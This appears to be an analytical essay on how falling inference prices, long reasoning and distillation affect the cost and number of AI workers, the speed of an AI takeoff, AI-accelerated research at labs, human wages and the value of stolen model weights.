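An AI worker that costs more than a person today may cost much less in two years. The comparisons with human wages used prices from around the time each model came out, and those prices fall over time. Epoch AI therefore expects the burden of long reasoning to be temporary.

### Two prices that move in opposite directions

The cost of the best performance is the price per task of the strongest current model, while the cost of a fixed level of performance is the lowest price per task of any model that reaches a certain score. The best performance can become more expensive even as every fixed level becomes cheaper, because each new leading model does some things that no earlier model could do at any price.

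*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by the price of those tokens at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the leading models rose 3- to 18-fold a year because they were larger and reasoned for longer. At those rates, if the best score costs $1 per question this year, the same score will cost 10 to 20 cents next year, and next year's best score will cost $3 to $18.

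Higher spending also explains part of the progress in scores. On GPQA Diamond, the science test, scores rose about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. Spending explains much less of the progress in mathematics and software engineering.

OpenAI's releases in autumn 2026 changed both prices within weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol by 6 points on its Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Two cheaper models soon caught up with Astra (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol*, 2026; Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

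| Model | Date of results | Score compared with GPT-6 Astra | Cost per task compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Earlier | 6 points lower | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 September | – | 100% ($3.26) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 1 point lower | 22% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | About the same | About 15% |

Customers who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra paid almost two-thirds more per task, but ten weeks later they could get Astra's performance for 85% less.

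### How fast a fixed level gets cheaper

In February 2026, Epoch AI illustrated the falling cost of a given ability with FrontierMath, its set of expert mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27%. By December, GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million for the same score. Each of GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so using 8.6 times fewer of them cut the total cost only about threefold. A threefold cut in eight months is about fivefold a year, the bottom of the 5- to 10-fold range that Epoch AI gave as a very rough general trend.

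Epoch AI has since made a more careful estimate. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year (0.53⁴ ≈ 0.08). It fell more slowly for games, at 7- to 10-fold a year, and faster for mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold.

The cost of some levels of ability has fallen much faster than average. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna could do it for 0.04 cents, a fall of more than 80-fold a year. At the average rate, the cost after 18 months would have been about 0.6 cents.

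The cost of reaching a level of performance falls fastest when that level is new. Roodman and Bye found that it initially falls 75-fold a year, but that the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. They suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar pattern across levels, with costs falling 31-fold a year for the highest range of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold a year for the lowest.

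The savings can change which projects are worth doing. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* describes a project to check about ten thousand scientific papers for reuse of data from a public archive. One pass through the papers cost a little over $100 in August 2026, but the same quality of work would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices.

One estimate, from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), is much less optimistic. Zhu collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and used test scores to adjust for model quality. Adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of slightly more than two. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price of a token fell.

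Longer reasoning can't fully explain the gap between twofold and 13-fold, because Epoch AI's costs also include every token a model uses. The choice of models probably matters more. Roodman follows the cheapest way to reach each score, whereas Zhu follows prices across the market, including those of poor-value models. When Gundlach and colleagues included poor-value models, their estimates of the fall shrank by almost a factor of two.

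An employer who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate model should therefore see costs fall at a rate closer to Epoch AI's. One who stays with the same model will save very little, since Zhu found that the price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year.

### What makes the work cheaper

The cost of a task is the product of three things:

tokens per task × computation per token × cost of computation

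The cost of a task is the number of tokens it uses times the computation per token times the price of computation, so moderate improvements in all three multiply. Halving the first two and cutting the price by a third would reduce the cost of the task to a sixth.

Developers can reduce the number of tokens a model uses by training it to reach the same answer with shorter reasoning that has less repetition and fewer dead ends, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* states that both models do better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. In the FrontierMath example, the entire saving comes from shorter answers, because the price per token went up.

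Better training lets a model with fewer parameters match an older, larger one, which reduces the computation per token. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open-weight models that can run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

Distillation is one way to improve a small model. A developer has a larger, stronger model work through many problems, then trains the small model to reproduce the stronger model's reasoning and answers. The small model can learn a good approach without trial and error because the larger model has already found one.

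Companies have also made models cheaper to serve. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Sparse attention relates each new token to only some of the earlier text. Compressing the KV cache leaves room for more users on the same chips.

For agents, much of the saving can come from spending less on the text they read. GPT-6.1 Sol replaced GPT-6 Sol after a week and cost 31% less per task, even though it wrote 10 to 30% more tokens. The price per written token was the same, so the whole saving must have come from the text the model read. OpenAI had raised the discount on cached text from 90% to 95%, which halves the price of rereading it.

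Better chips lower the cost of computation, and competition lowers the profit that companies add to it. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which leave little room for profit because any company can offer them. After also removing the effect of cheaper hardware, they attributed about a threefold fall in the cost of a given ability each year to better algorithms. They counted almost every technical improvement apart from hardware as algorithmic, including distillation and better training data.

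Only the technical improvements let the same chips run more AI workers. If a company halves its price by accepting less profit, its customers save money but its chips can't run any more copies of the model.

### How long a costly ability stays out of reach

If the cost of an ability falls by the same factor every year, the wait until it becomes affordable is

years = ln(current cost ÷ affordable cost) ÷ ln(yearly fall)

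where ln is the natural logarithm. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that can perfectly reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model, but only for $50,000. If a customer would pay at most $2,000, the AI is 25 times too expensive. With a tenfold fall each year, the wait is ln 25 ÷ ln 10, or 1.4 years.

| How much too expensive | Wait at a 2-fold yearly fall | 5-fold | 10-fold | 13-fold |
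|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.3 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.9 years |
| 100 times | 6.6 years | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 1,000 times | 10.0 years | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 2.7 years |

Using Zhu's estimate instead of the others lengthens the wait from two or three years to more than six, while the difference between 10-fold and 13-fold hardly matters.

A constant rate is also a simplification. Suppose the yearly fall in cost slows steadily from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over the first two years, as Roodman and Bye's figures suggest, and then stays at 4.7-fold. An ability that is 100 times too expensive then becomes affordable after about 1.4 years, sooner than at a constant 13-fold a year. One that is 10,000 times too expensive takes 4.2 years instead of 3.6. The 13-fold average therefore overstates the delay when long reasoning raises the cost only moderately, and understates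 it when the increase is extreme.

The formula can also estimate how long a company with limited chips needs to regain a lost workforce. If reasoning 100 times longer has cut the number of worker-equivalents to 1%, and algorithms improve threefold a year, the same chips would support the original number after 4.2 years. If the growing stock of chips also keeps raising capacity for agent work 4.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in the year to late 2026, the combined growth is almost 14-fold a year and the wait drops to about 1.8 years. That growth in capacity is for the industry as a whole, so a company that can't get its share of new chips will wait longer.

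Cheaper tokens also change how much reasoning is worth buying. The earlier software example compared three amounts of reasoning on a job for which an engineer charges $180 and checking each attempt costs $40. The next table shows the cost per success if the cost of each run falls 13-fold a year while checking costs and success rates stay the same.

| Tokens | Now | After one year | After two years |
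|---|---|---|---|
| Usual number | $82.60 | $80.20 | $80.02 |
| 10 times as many | $66.25 | $51.25 | $50.10 |
| 100 times as many | $188.89 | $55.56 | $45.30 |

The longest reasoning costs more than the engineer at first but becomes the cheapest choice within two years. Over those two years, the lowest cost per success drops from $66.25 to $45.30. About three-quarters of that saving comes from cheaper tokens, and the rest from checking fewer failed attempts. In the second year, the employer's spending on tokens falls by only about a third, from $1.25 to $0.85 per success, because the cheapest choice now uses ten times as many tokens.

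### Training on the results of long reasoning

These projections assume that the cost falls regardless of what a developer does. A developer can also lower the cost directly by using long reasoning to train a model that no longer needs to reason at length.

Ord's example of how this might work is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go. Its central model estimates which moves a strong player would choose in a given position and who will probably win. The model can play using these estimates alone, but it plays far better when combined with a search program, which calls the model thousands of times to explore possible moves and replies before choosing a move. The search does the same job as long reasoning in a language model.

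Training repeated two steps. In the first, amplification, the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching before every move so that it played better than the model could alone. The second, distillation, trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. This improved the model's guesses without search, so the next round of search started from better guesses and produced still better moves to learn from. Researchers call this process iterated distillation and amplification.

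Within 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero could beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to none. AlphaGo Zero stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord gives the final ratings on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
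| AlphaGo Zero without search | 3,055 |
| Best human players | Low 3,000s |

Without any search, the model played at about the level of a human professional. A developer could therefore run many professional-level players very cheaply, since each move would take one use of the model instead of thousands.

But the strongest play still needed a lot of computation on every move. AlphaGo Zero was 2,130 points stronger with search than without it, which implies odds of roughly 200,000 to one in a game between the two versions. Without search, the final model was also weaker than AlphaGo Lee, so distillation had captured only part of what search could do. Go therefore supports both sides of the argument about AI workers, since training also greatly reduced the computation needed for a fixed level of play.

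### From a cost per task to a one-off cost

A developer could amplify a language model by letting it reason at length, then distill the result by training the next model to give the same final answers without the reasoning. If this worked, the developer could repeat it, and each new model would start with the abilities its predecessor needed long reasoning to reach.

The invented company from the first section spent $100 million on training and $2 on each task, or $20 with ten times as much reasoning. Suppose it now runs the long-reasoning version on 50 million practice tasks, at a cost of $1 billion, and uses the results to train a model that does equally well for $2 a task. Over ten billion tasks, the original training adds 1 cent to each task and the practice tasks add 10 cents, for a total of $2.11 per task. Selling the long reasoning directly would have cost the company $20.01 per task.

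Each task costs $18 less, so the extra spending pays for itself after about 56 million tasks. A company with only ten million tasks would lose money on it. Distillation therefore makes most sense for work that many customers need, and a company might use long reasoning for rare and difficult tasks.

The effect on the number of workers is just as large. Using 100 times as many tokens per task cut Epoch AI's 7 million worker-equivalents to 70,000. If distillation removes the need for those extra tokens without making the model larger, the same chips can supply 7 million again. As Gwern argued, inference during training could thus make very large numbers of cheap copies plausible again.

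Ord considers this plausible but is far from sure it will work. Improvement might level off after a few rounds. Each round might take too long, the process might need too many rounds, or engineers might spend years overcoming obstacles. Distilling each new model might also require a rapidly growing number of parameters. The company would then avoid the long reasoning but pay more for every token. If the new model needs ten times as many active parameters, the workforce in the example recovers to only 700,000.

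Go is also an unusually favourable case because every game has a clear winner, which shows which side played better. Mathematics and programming offer similar checks, but business plans and legal opinions don't. Ord suggests that a developer could have a model draft and edit many essays and keep only those the model judges best, but if the model judges badly, its successor would be trained on its mistakes.

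Evidence from 2026 is encouraging but indirect. GPT-6.2 Sol quickly caught up with GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with successful distillation but could also be due to other improvements in training. Epoch AI notes that models have quickly become better at solving problems without writing out any reasoning, which suggests that tasks that once needed long reasoning could soon need much less. Epoch AI doubts that RL is behind this trend and thinks it may depend on larger models, which would cancel some of the saving.

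### Small models and flattering tests

Distillation may make a model worse in ways that test scores don't show. Epoch AI says heavily distilled models seem more brittle, meaning they are more likely to fail when a task differs from those they were trained on. They also do disproportionately well on benchmarks, the standard tests behind nearly all the price estimates. Part of the measured fall in price could therefore come from models that match an older model's score but are less useful.

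A model's combined score can rise even when the model gets worse at one kind of work. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on a separate index of coding work. Artificial Analysis attributed the drop in coding mainly to a 14-point fall on one test, where the new model more often left important facts out of its answers.

Test questions can also leak into training data, which raises a model's score without making it more capable. When Zhu excluded tests that showed signs of this, the ranking of the models barely changed, but the estimated yearly price fall changed by 0.49 log points, a large change to an estimate of 0.73. A price index depends on how far apart the models' scores are as well as on their order, so the estimated rate can be unreliable even when the ranking looks reliable.

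There may also be a size below which a model can't work well as a general agent, however well its developer distils it. Epoch AI thinks such a minimum is likely, but gives no number. Some models divide their parameters among specialised parts, called experts, and use only a few experts at a time. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that each expert may also need to be a certain size to be useful. If so, the computation per token will eventually stop falling, and further savings will have to come from shorter reasoning, more efficient serving and better chips.

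A slowdown would matter most for abilities that start out very expensive. If costs fall tenfold in the first year and only threefold a year after that, an ability that is 100 times too expensive takes 3.1 years to become affordable, rather than the 2.0 years it would take if costs kept falling tenfold a year.

Brittleness could cost an employer more than the cheaper tokens save. In the software example, a model that costs $1.30 per attempt and succeeds half the time costs $82.60 per success, including $40 to check each attempt. Suppose a distilled model has the same benchmark score and costs $0.13 per attempt, but succeeds on 40% of real jobs. Its cost per success is ($0.13 + $40) ÷ 0.4, or about $100.

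## Judging what follows for takeoff and the spread of AI labour

Ord argues that costly reasoning would soften the impact of human-level AI's arrival. If the first systems able to do a job cost more than the people doing it now, replacing those people would lose money, and there would be too few copies to change the economy at once. The argument is weakest for AI research, where a developer needs only a few thousand AI workers and can afford to spend heavily on each.

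### From profit to more chips

One step in Karnofsky's case for a fast takeoff is that AI workers earn money, which their owner spends on chips to run more of them. Ord thinks this loop could be powerful if AI workers cost much less than people. But each tenfold increase in inference at deployment may multiply their cost by up to ten, which would shrink or remove the profit.

Suppose a company buys a chip for $40,000 that lasts four years, so it costs $10,000 a year. The company charges as much for the AI's work as a person would, and has no other expenses.

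| AI cost as a share of the human wage | Yearly income from one chip | New chips that income buys |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $333,000 | 8.3 |
| 10% | $100,000 | 2.5 |
| 30% | $33,000 | 0.8 |
| 100% | $10,000 | 0.25 |
| 300% | $3,300 | 0.08 |

At 100%, four years of income pay for only one replacement chip, so the workforce stops growing. Above 100%, the company loses money on every chip.

Whether AI workers cost 3% or 10% of a human wage matters less than it seems from the table, because companies can't buy chips faster than factories make them. The world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An owner whose AI workers cost 10% of a human wage could afford to expand about that fast. If each task took ten times as many tokens as in Redwood Research's measurement of 3%, the loop would slow noticeably,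 and if it took a hundred times as many, the loop would stop until costs fell.

The loop has been running quickly even though the leading products now reason at length. The combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI reports that the company then agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of a second one for up to $15 billion a year. Investors also pay for some of these chips, so revenue isn't the whole explanation. But customers have clearly found enough work for which long reasoning is worth the price.

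### How much warning a high price would give

Ord also sees a benefit in a high starting price. Governments could watch demonstrations of human-level systems, and safety researchers could study them, before the systems were cheap enough to transform society.

The length of this period depends on the starting price and how fast it falls. If costs fall 13-fold a year, an AI worker that initially costs three times a human wage will match that wage after about five months, while one that costs 100 times the wage will take 1.8 years. Five months is very little time to pass a law, but it might be enough to prepare an emergency response.

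The starting price of AI labour will vary by job. Ord acknowledges that AI is already better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, so he suggests asking whether the first system that can do a particular job better than a person costs more or less than that person. An AI might replace translators cheaply years before it can do an auditor's work at any price. Governments would then see a series of smaller changes, some with almost no warning.

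The warning also disappears if the developer keeps its best model private. Ord points out that a company using inference during training could make its leading model much more intelligent without anyone outside knowing. The extra computation would count under the EU AI Act, but the Act requires oversight only when a company places the model on the EU market. By then the company might have distilled the costly model into a cheap one, so the public would first see the new ability when it was already cheap to use. Ord therefore argues that companies should have to disclose what their systems can do and how they plan to improve them.

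### Why AI research is different

A company doesn't need millions of AI workers to speed up its own research. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that all the frontier laboratories together employ 10,000 people, not all of them researchers. Its median estimate of OpenAI's AI workforce in autumn 2025 was 7 million worker-equivalents, 700 times as many.

A 100-fold increase in tokens per task would still leave 70,000 AI workers, or seven for every person at the laboratories. The same increase would reduce the low end of Epoch AI's range from 400,000 to 4,000.

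OpenAI couldn't put all 70,000 AI workers on research without abandoning its customers. In Dean's forecast, the leading company uses 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. For OpenAI in autumn 2025, 6% of its computing power was about 14% of the chips it used to run models, enough for roughly 9,500 AI workers. That would nearly double the staff of the whole industry, if the AI could do the work.

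| Tokens per task | OpenAI's worker-equivalents | With 6% of its computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Usual number | 7 million | 950,000 |
| 100 times as many | 70,000 | 9,500 |
| 1,000 times as many | 7,000 | 950 |

At 1,000 times as many tokens, the AI workforce is small compared with the human one. Ord's argument therefore applies to a research takeoff if reasoning uses enough tokens, but limiting a takeoff takes a much larger increase in tokens than limiting AI labour across the whole economy.

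A developer may also be willing to spend more on running an AI researcher than it would pay a person. A result that lets the company release a better model a month early could be worth far more than the salary of the person who would otherwise have found it. The company also can't easily hire ten times as many leading researchers, but it can move chips between uses within days.

### What OpenAI spends on its researchers' agents

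OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026, the median researcher in its research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, which are what it charges outside developers. The researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an engineer costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so the heaviest users' agents cost at least seven times as much.

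Average use is also high. The top tenth of researchers add at least $700 a day to the average and the next 40% add at least $240, so the average researcher's agents use at least $940 a day. At list prices, that is about what it would cost OpenAI to give each researcher an engineer as an assistant.

Running these agents probably costs OpenAI less than the list price, which includes a profit margin. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed its internal costs. If computing makes up half of the list price, $940 of use costs OpenAI $470.

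But the chips could have other uses. If OpenAI has more customers than it can serve, every hour of chip time its researchers use costs it revenue from an outside customer, so the list price is a fair measure of that cost. Chips can also move between research projects. In August, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power used for reinforcement learning with those models fell by 59% in a week. The computing power used with other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the loss.

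OpenAI also reports that agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, total agent running time was less than human working time. Comparing the agents with people requires knowing how much human work each hour of running time replaced. Two invented cases show how much the comparison depends on this, using $940 a day and the 24.8 hours that agents run for each eight-hour human day.

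| Human work replaced by one hour of running | Human hours replaced per day | Cost per human hour replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4.1 | $227 |
| 1 hour | 24.8 | $38 |

In the first case, the agents cost almost twice as much as an engineer at $120 an hour, and in the second about a third as much. OpenAI's figures are consistent with both cases. They show that the company is willing to spend at a rate where it could be paying more than human wages, but not that it is doing so.

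The need for human help still limits how much the agents can do, since people had to help with over half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks. If a researcher must step in every hour or so, doubling the number of agents doubles the interruptions, however cheap the tokens are. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the text the agents wrote, so people were still choosing what to work on.

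Other signs suggest that the agents are useful. Researchers posted fewer requests for technical help in one of OpenAI's main support channels, and fewer of them came to several teams' help sessions. One of those teams stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had grown too. OpenAI doesn't expect overall progress to rise as fast as these measures, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

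### Conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up research

Google DeepMind has given two different impressions, within two months, of how much AI is speeding up its AI research. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved.

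On 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and linked it to the faster release of new models, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The two statements may not contradict each other. The article uses "recursive self-improvement" for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, uses the term just as broadly. An AI that finds bugs meets this definition even if development is no faster overall because researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. The October report is better evidence on the overall pace because it was written to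 assess that pace, while the executive's interview remark includes no measurement.

Anthropic seems to have accelerated more. METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, converted this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). METR would not be surprised by a total speedup from 1.3 to 3. If AI's share stays at 80% across that range, the speedup due to AI is between 1.2 and 2.4.

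The estimate changed the AI Futures Project's forecasts abruptly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November. In the November update, all the forecasters expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose the AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

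The forecast's methods give a wide range of dates. A simple extrapolation of how much researchers say AI speeds up their work points to mid-2028. The project's main model gives a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup.

Outsiders can't check much of the underlying evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Ord hopes that governments will see human-level systems early, but this seems less likely when even a detailed outside assessment has to leave out so much.

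Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also disputes how much of the speedup AI caused. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress, but doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Once Tadepalli allows for the extra chips, AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration drops from 80% to less than half.

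The same formula can estimate how much costly reasoning would slow automated research. Suppose AI does all the research labour, and a company spends a share s of its research chips, C, on running AI researchers and the rest on experiments. If each task takes k times as many tokens as usual,

progress ∝ (sC ÷ k)^0.55 × ((1 − s)C)^0.45

Raising k to 10 slows progress about 3.5-fold, and raising it to 100 slows it about 12.6-fold, so a month's progress would take about a year. The slowdown is smaller than k because experiments don't become more expensive. But Anthropic achieved its speedup at 2026 prices and token counts, so its current pace already reflects any slowdown from long reasoning. The effect Ord describes would slow research from here only if the next gains need much more reasoning than the last ones did.

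### When the AI workforce grows and when it shrinks

The wider economy needs far more workers than AI research does. Epoch AI notes that 7 million AI workers would be too few to cause explosive economic growth, even if they could do everything a person can. Whether their number grows depends on three rates:

growth in AI workforce = growth in chip capacity × growth in tokens per unit of capacity ÷ growth in tokens per task

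Chip capacity is the total computing power available to run models. Tokens per unit of capacity rises when developers find ways to generate more tokens with the same computing power. Tokens per task here means the number of tokens a model uses to do a fixed amount of human work.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. Li's estimates for the industry, a 4.6-fold rise in capacity for agent work and a 2.6-fold rise in raw computing power, imply about 1.8 times as many tokens per unit of computing power each year. If OpenAI keeps using the same share of its chips to run models, and tokens per task double, then

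4 × 1.8 ÷ 2 = 3.6

and 7 million worker-equivalents become 25 million in a year. If tokens per task rise tenfold instead,

4 × 1.8 ÷ 10 = 0.72

and the workforce shrinks to 5 million, even though the company has four times as much computing power. The dividing line is a 7.2-fold rise in tokens per task.

If the AI workforce grows 3.6-fold a year, it would take nearly five years to match the world's roughly 3.5 billion human workers. With no increase in tokens per task, it would take just over three. Doubling tokens per task every year therefore delays the match by less than two years, while a tenfold yearly increase prevents it.

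Tokens per task are unlikely to keep rising tenfold every year. The tokens needed for a given level of ability have usually fallen. GPT-5.2, for example, matched o4-mini's FrontierMath score with about an eighth of the tokens. Tokens per task rise when customers give AI harder work or want better results. A company that chooses ten times as much reasoning presumably expects the results to be worth more, so fewer AI workers may still produce more value.

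### Whose chips the workforce could use

OpenAI's fourfold growth was faster than the world's because its share of the world's chips was rising. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. The five developers with the most computing power, which also include xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta, probably used less than half. The rest of that computing power ran other companies' models, as well as systems such as those that choose which posts and ads people see.

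In principle, the two leading companies could get five to seven times as many chips by taking over everyone else's. That would offset a moderate increase in reasoning, but not a hundredfold one. They would also have to outbid the current users. The hourly price of an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks demand from these two companies probably caused the rise.

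If the two start with 20% of the world's stock and their holdings grow fourfold a year while the world's stock triples each year, they will have about 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. Replacing fourfold growth with threefold in the formula lowers the dividing line from a 7.2-fold to a 5.4-fold rise in tokens per task.

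For fourfold growth to continue beyond that point, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double every year. It is already close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world economic output. Epoch AI concludes that such increases would be possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Many AI workers might cause that growth, but it would have to begin before the economy could afford enough chips to run them. Long reasoning makes this harder because each worker needs more chips.

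### What happens to human wages

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson considers what happens to pay when employers can copy workers, which he imagines as software copies of human brains. If any company can make another copy, competition between copies pushes their pay down to the cost of running one more, which is mostly hardware. A person who does the same work can't charge much more than that.

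Costly reasoning raises this limit. Suppose an AI engineer costs $9,600 a day when it first becomes available, ten times as much as a human engineer at $960. At that price, employers have no reason to replace human engineers. If the cost falls 13-fold a year, the AI costs $738 a day after one year and $57 after two. The human engineer's pay is safe for almost 11 months and then comes under severe pressure.

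Hanson's earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) adds that machines can raise wages before they lower them. While computers are expensive, they take over only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and people become more productive at everything else. Later, when computers can do most jobs cheaply, wages may fall as fast as computer prices. Long reasoning could extend the first period by keeping AI expensive. If an employer can afford AI for only a few difficult questions a day, its accountants may become more valuable, because they can take on more clients and still do most of the work.

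Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, reaches a related conclusion in *We Won't Be Missed* (2025). He assumes that AI can eventually do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power. As computing power expands, the economy automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, and people may keep some of the less essential work. In the long run, a person's pay approaches the value of the computing power needed to replace them:

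hourly wage = computation needed to do an hour of the person's work × value of a unit of computation

The value of a unit of computation is what it could earn in its best alternative use. If an hour of accounting takes a million tokens and the computing power for a million tokens is worth $1, the accountant's wage approaches $1 an hour. If the same work takes 100 million tokens, the wage approaches $100. People therefore earn more for work that an AI can do only with long reasoning, because doing it themselves saves more computing power.

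Restrepo's wage can therefore stay higher than Hanson's when chips are scarce. In Hanson's account, more companies make chips and run copies until pay falls to the cost of production. In Restrepo's, pay depends on what the chips could earn elsewhere, which during a shortage can be well above what they cost to make. In an essay discussed in Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, Dwarkesh Patel argues that computing could become ten or more times as expensive in the coming years because AI systems will put it to such valuable use. If computing became ten times as valuable and nothing else changed, the accountant's $100 an hour would become $1,000.

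Even so, people as a group could end up with a tiny share of total income. In Restrepo's long run, output rises in proportion to labour and computing power together. If AI supplies 99 worker-equivalents for every person, and both earn the same for the same work, people receive 1% of the income. If tasks needed 100 times as many tokens, the same chips would supply 0.99 worker-equivalents per person, and people would receive about half. This somewhat overstates how well the need for more tokens protects people's share, because an economy with so little AI labour might not have reached Restrepo's long run. The share would also fall again once computing power grew faster than tokens per task.

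Both theories apply only to work that AI can do from start to finish. If a person still has to check the result, the employer pays for the checking as well as the tokens, and the checker's pay won't necessarily fall as computing gets cheaper.

### What companies spend on tokens

Company budgets in 2026 suggest that employers mostly buy tokens to help their staff. Apple reportedly limits some engineers to $300 a day, or $75,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI's median researcher uses at least $150,000 of inference a year at list prices, and one at the 90th percentile uses at least $1.75 million. These amounts are comparable to a salary or much larger, but the companies pay them on top of salaries.

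OpenAI's *The work now within reach* argues that customers spend more as they find more value, partly by taking on work that used to need too much of a specialist's time. OpenAI sells the tokens, so it has a financial interest in this view, but its own researchers' spending is consistent with it.

Such budgets can't yet spread very far. If the roughly 14 million software engineers who use AI every day each spent $300 a day on it, they would spend about $1 trillion a year, as much as the world was investing in AI chips and data centres. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even if all of that revenue came from engineers spending $300 a day, there would be only 600,000 of them.

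## Judging who can use the strongest performance

To get the best work AI can do, a person needs a model, chips to run it on, enough money to keep them running, and permission from the developer or the government. Long reasoning makes a model's weights less valuable to a company with millions of tasks, but not to someone with only ten. It also means two customers of the same model can get very different results, depending on how much each can pay.

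### What a thief saves

Anyone who has a model's weights can run it without the developer's help. Stealing the weights saves the cost of developing the model, but the thief must still pay for inference. Ord therefore expects that if progress comes mostly from using more inference at deployment, stolen weights will be worth less to anyone who wants to use them at scale.

The next table uses GPT-5 to give a sense of how much less. It is based on Epoch AI's estimates of what OpenAI spent on development before the launch and on inference while GPT-5 was its flagship. The hypothetical thief in the table wants to serve as many customers as OpenAI did, for as long.

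| Inference per task | Development cost the thief avoids | Inference cost the thief still pays | Share of the total avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2025 | $5 billion | $4 billion | 56% |
| 10 times as much | $5 billion | $40 billion | 11% |
| 100 times as much | $5 billion | $400 billion | 1% |

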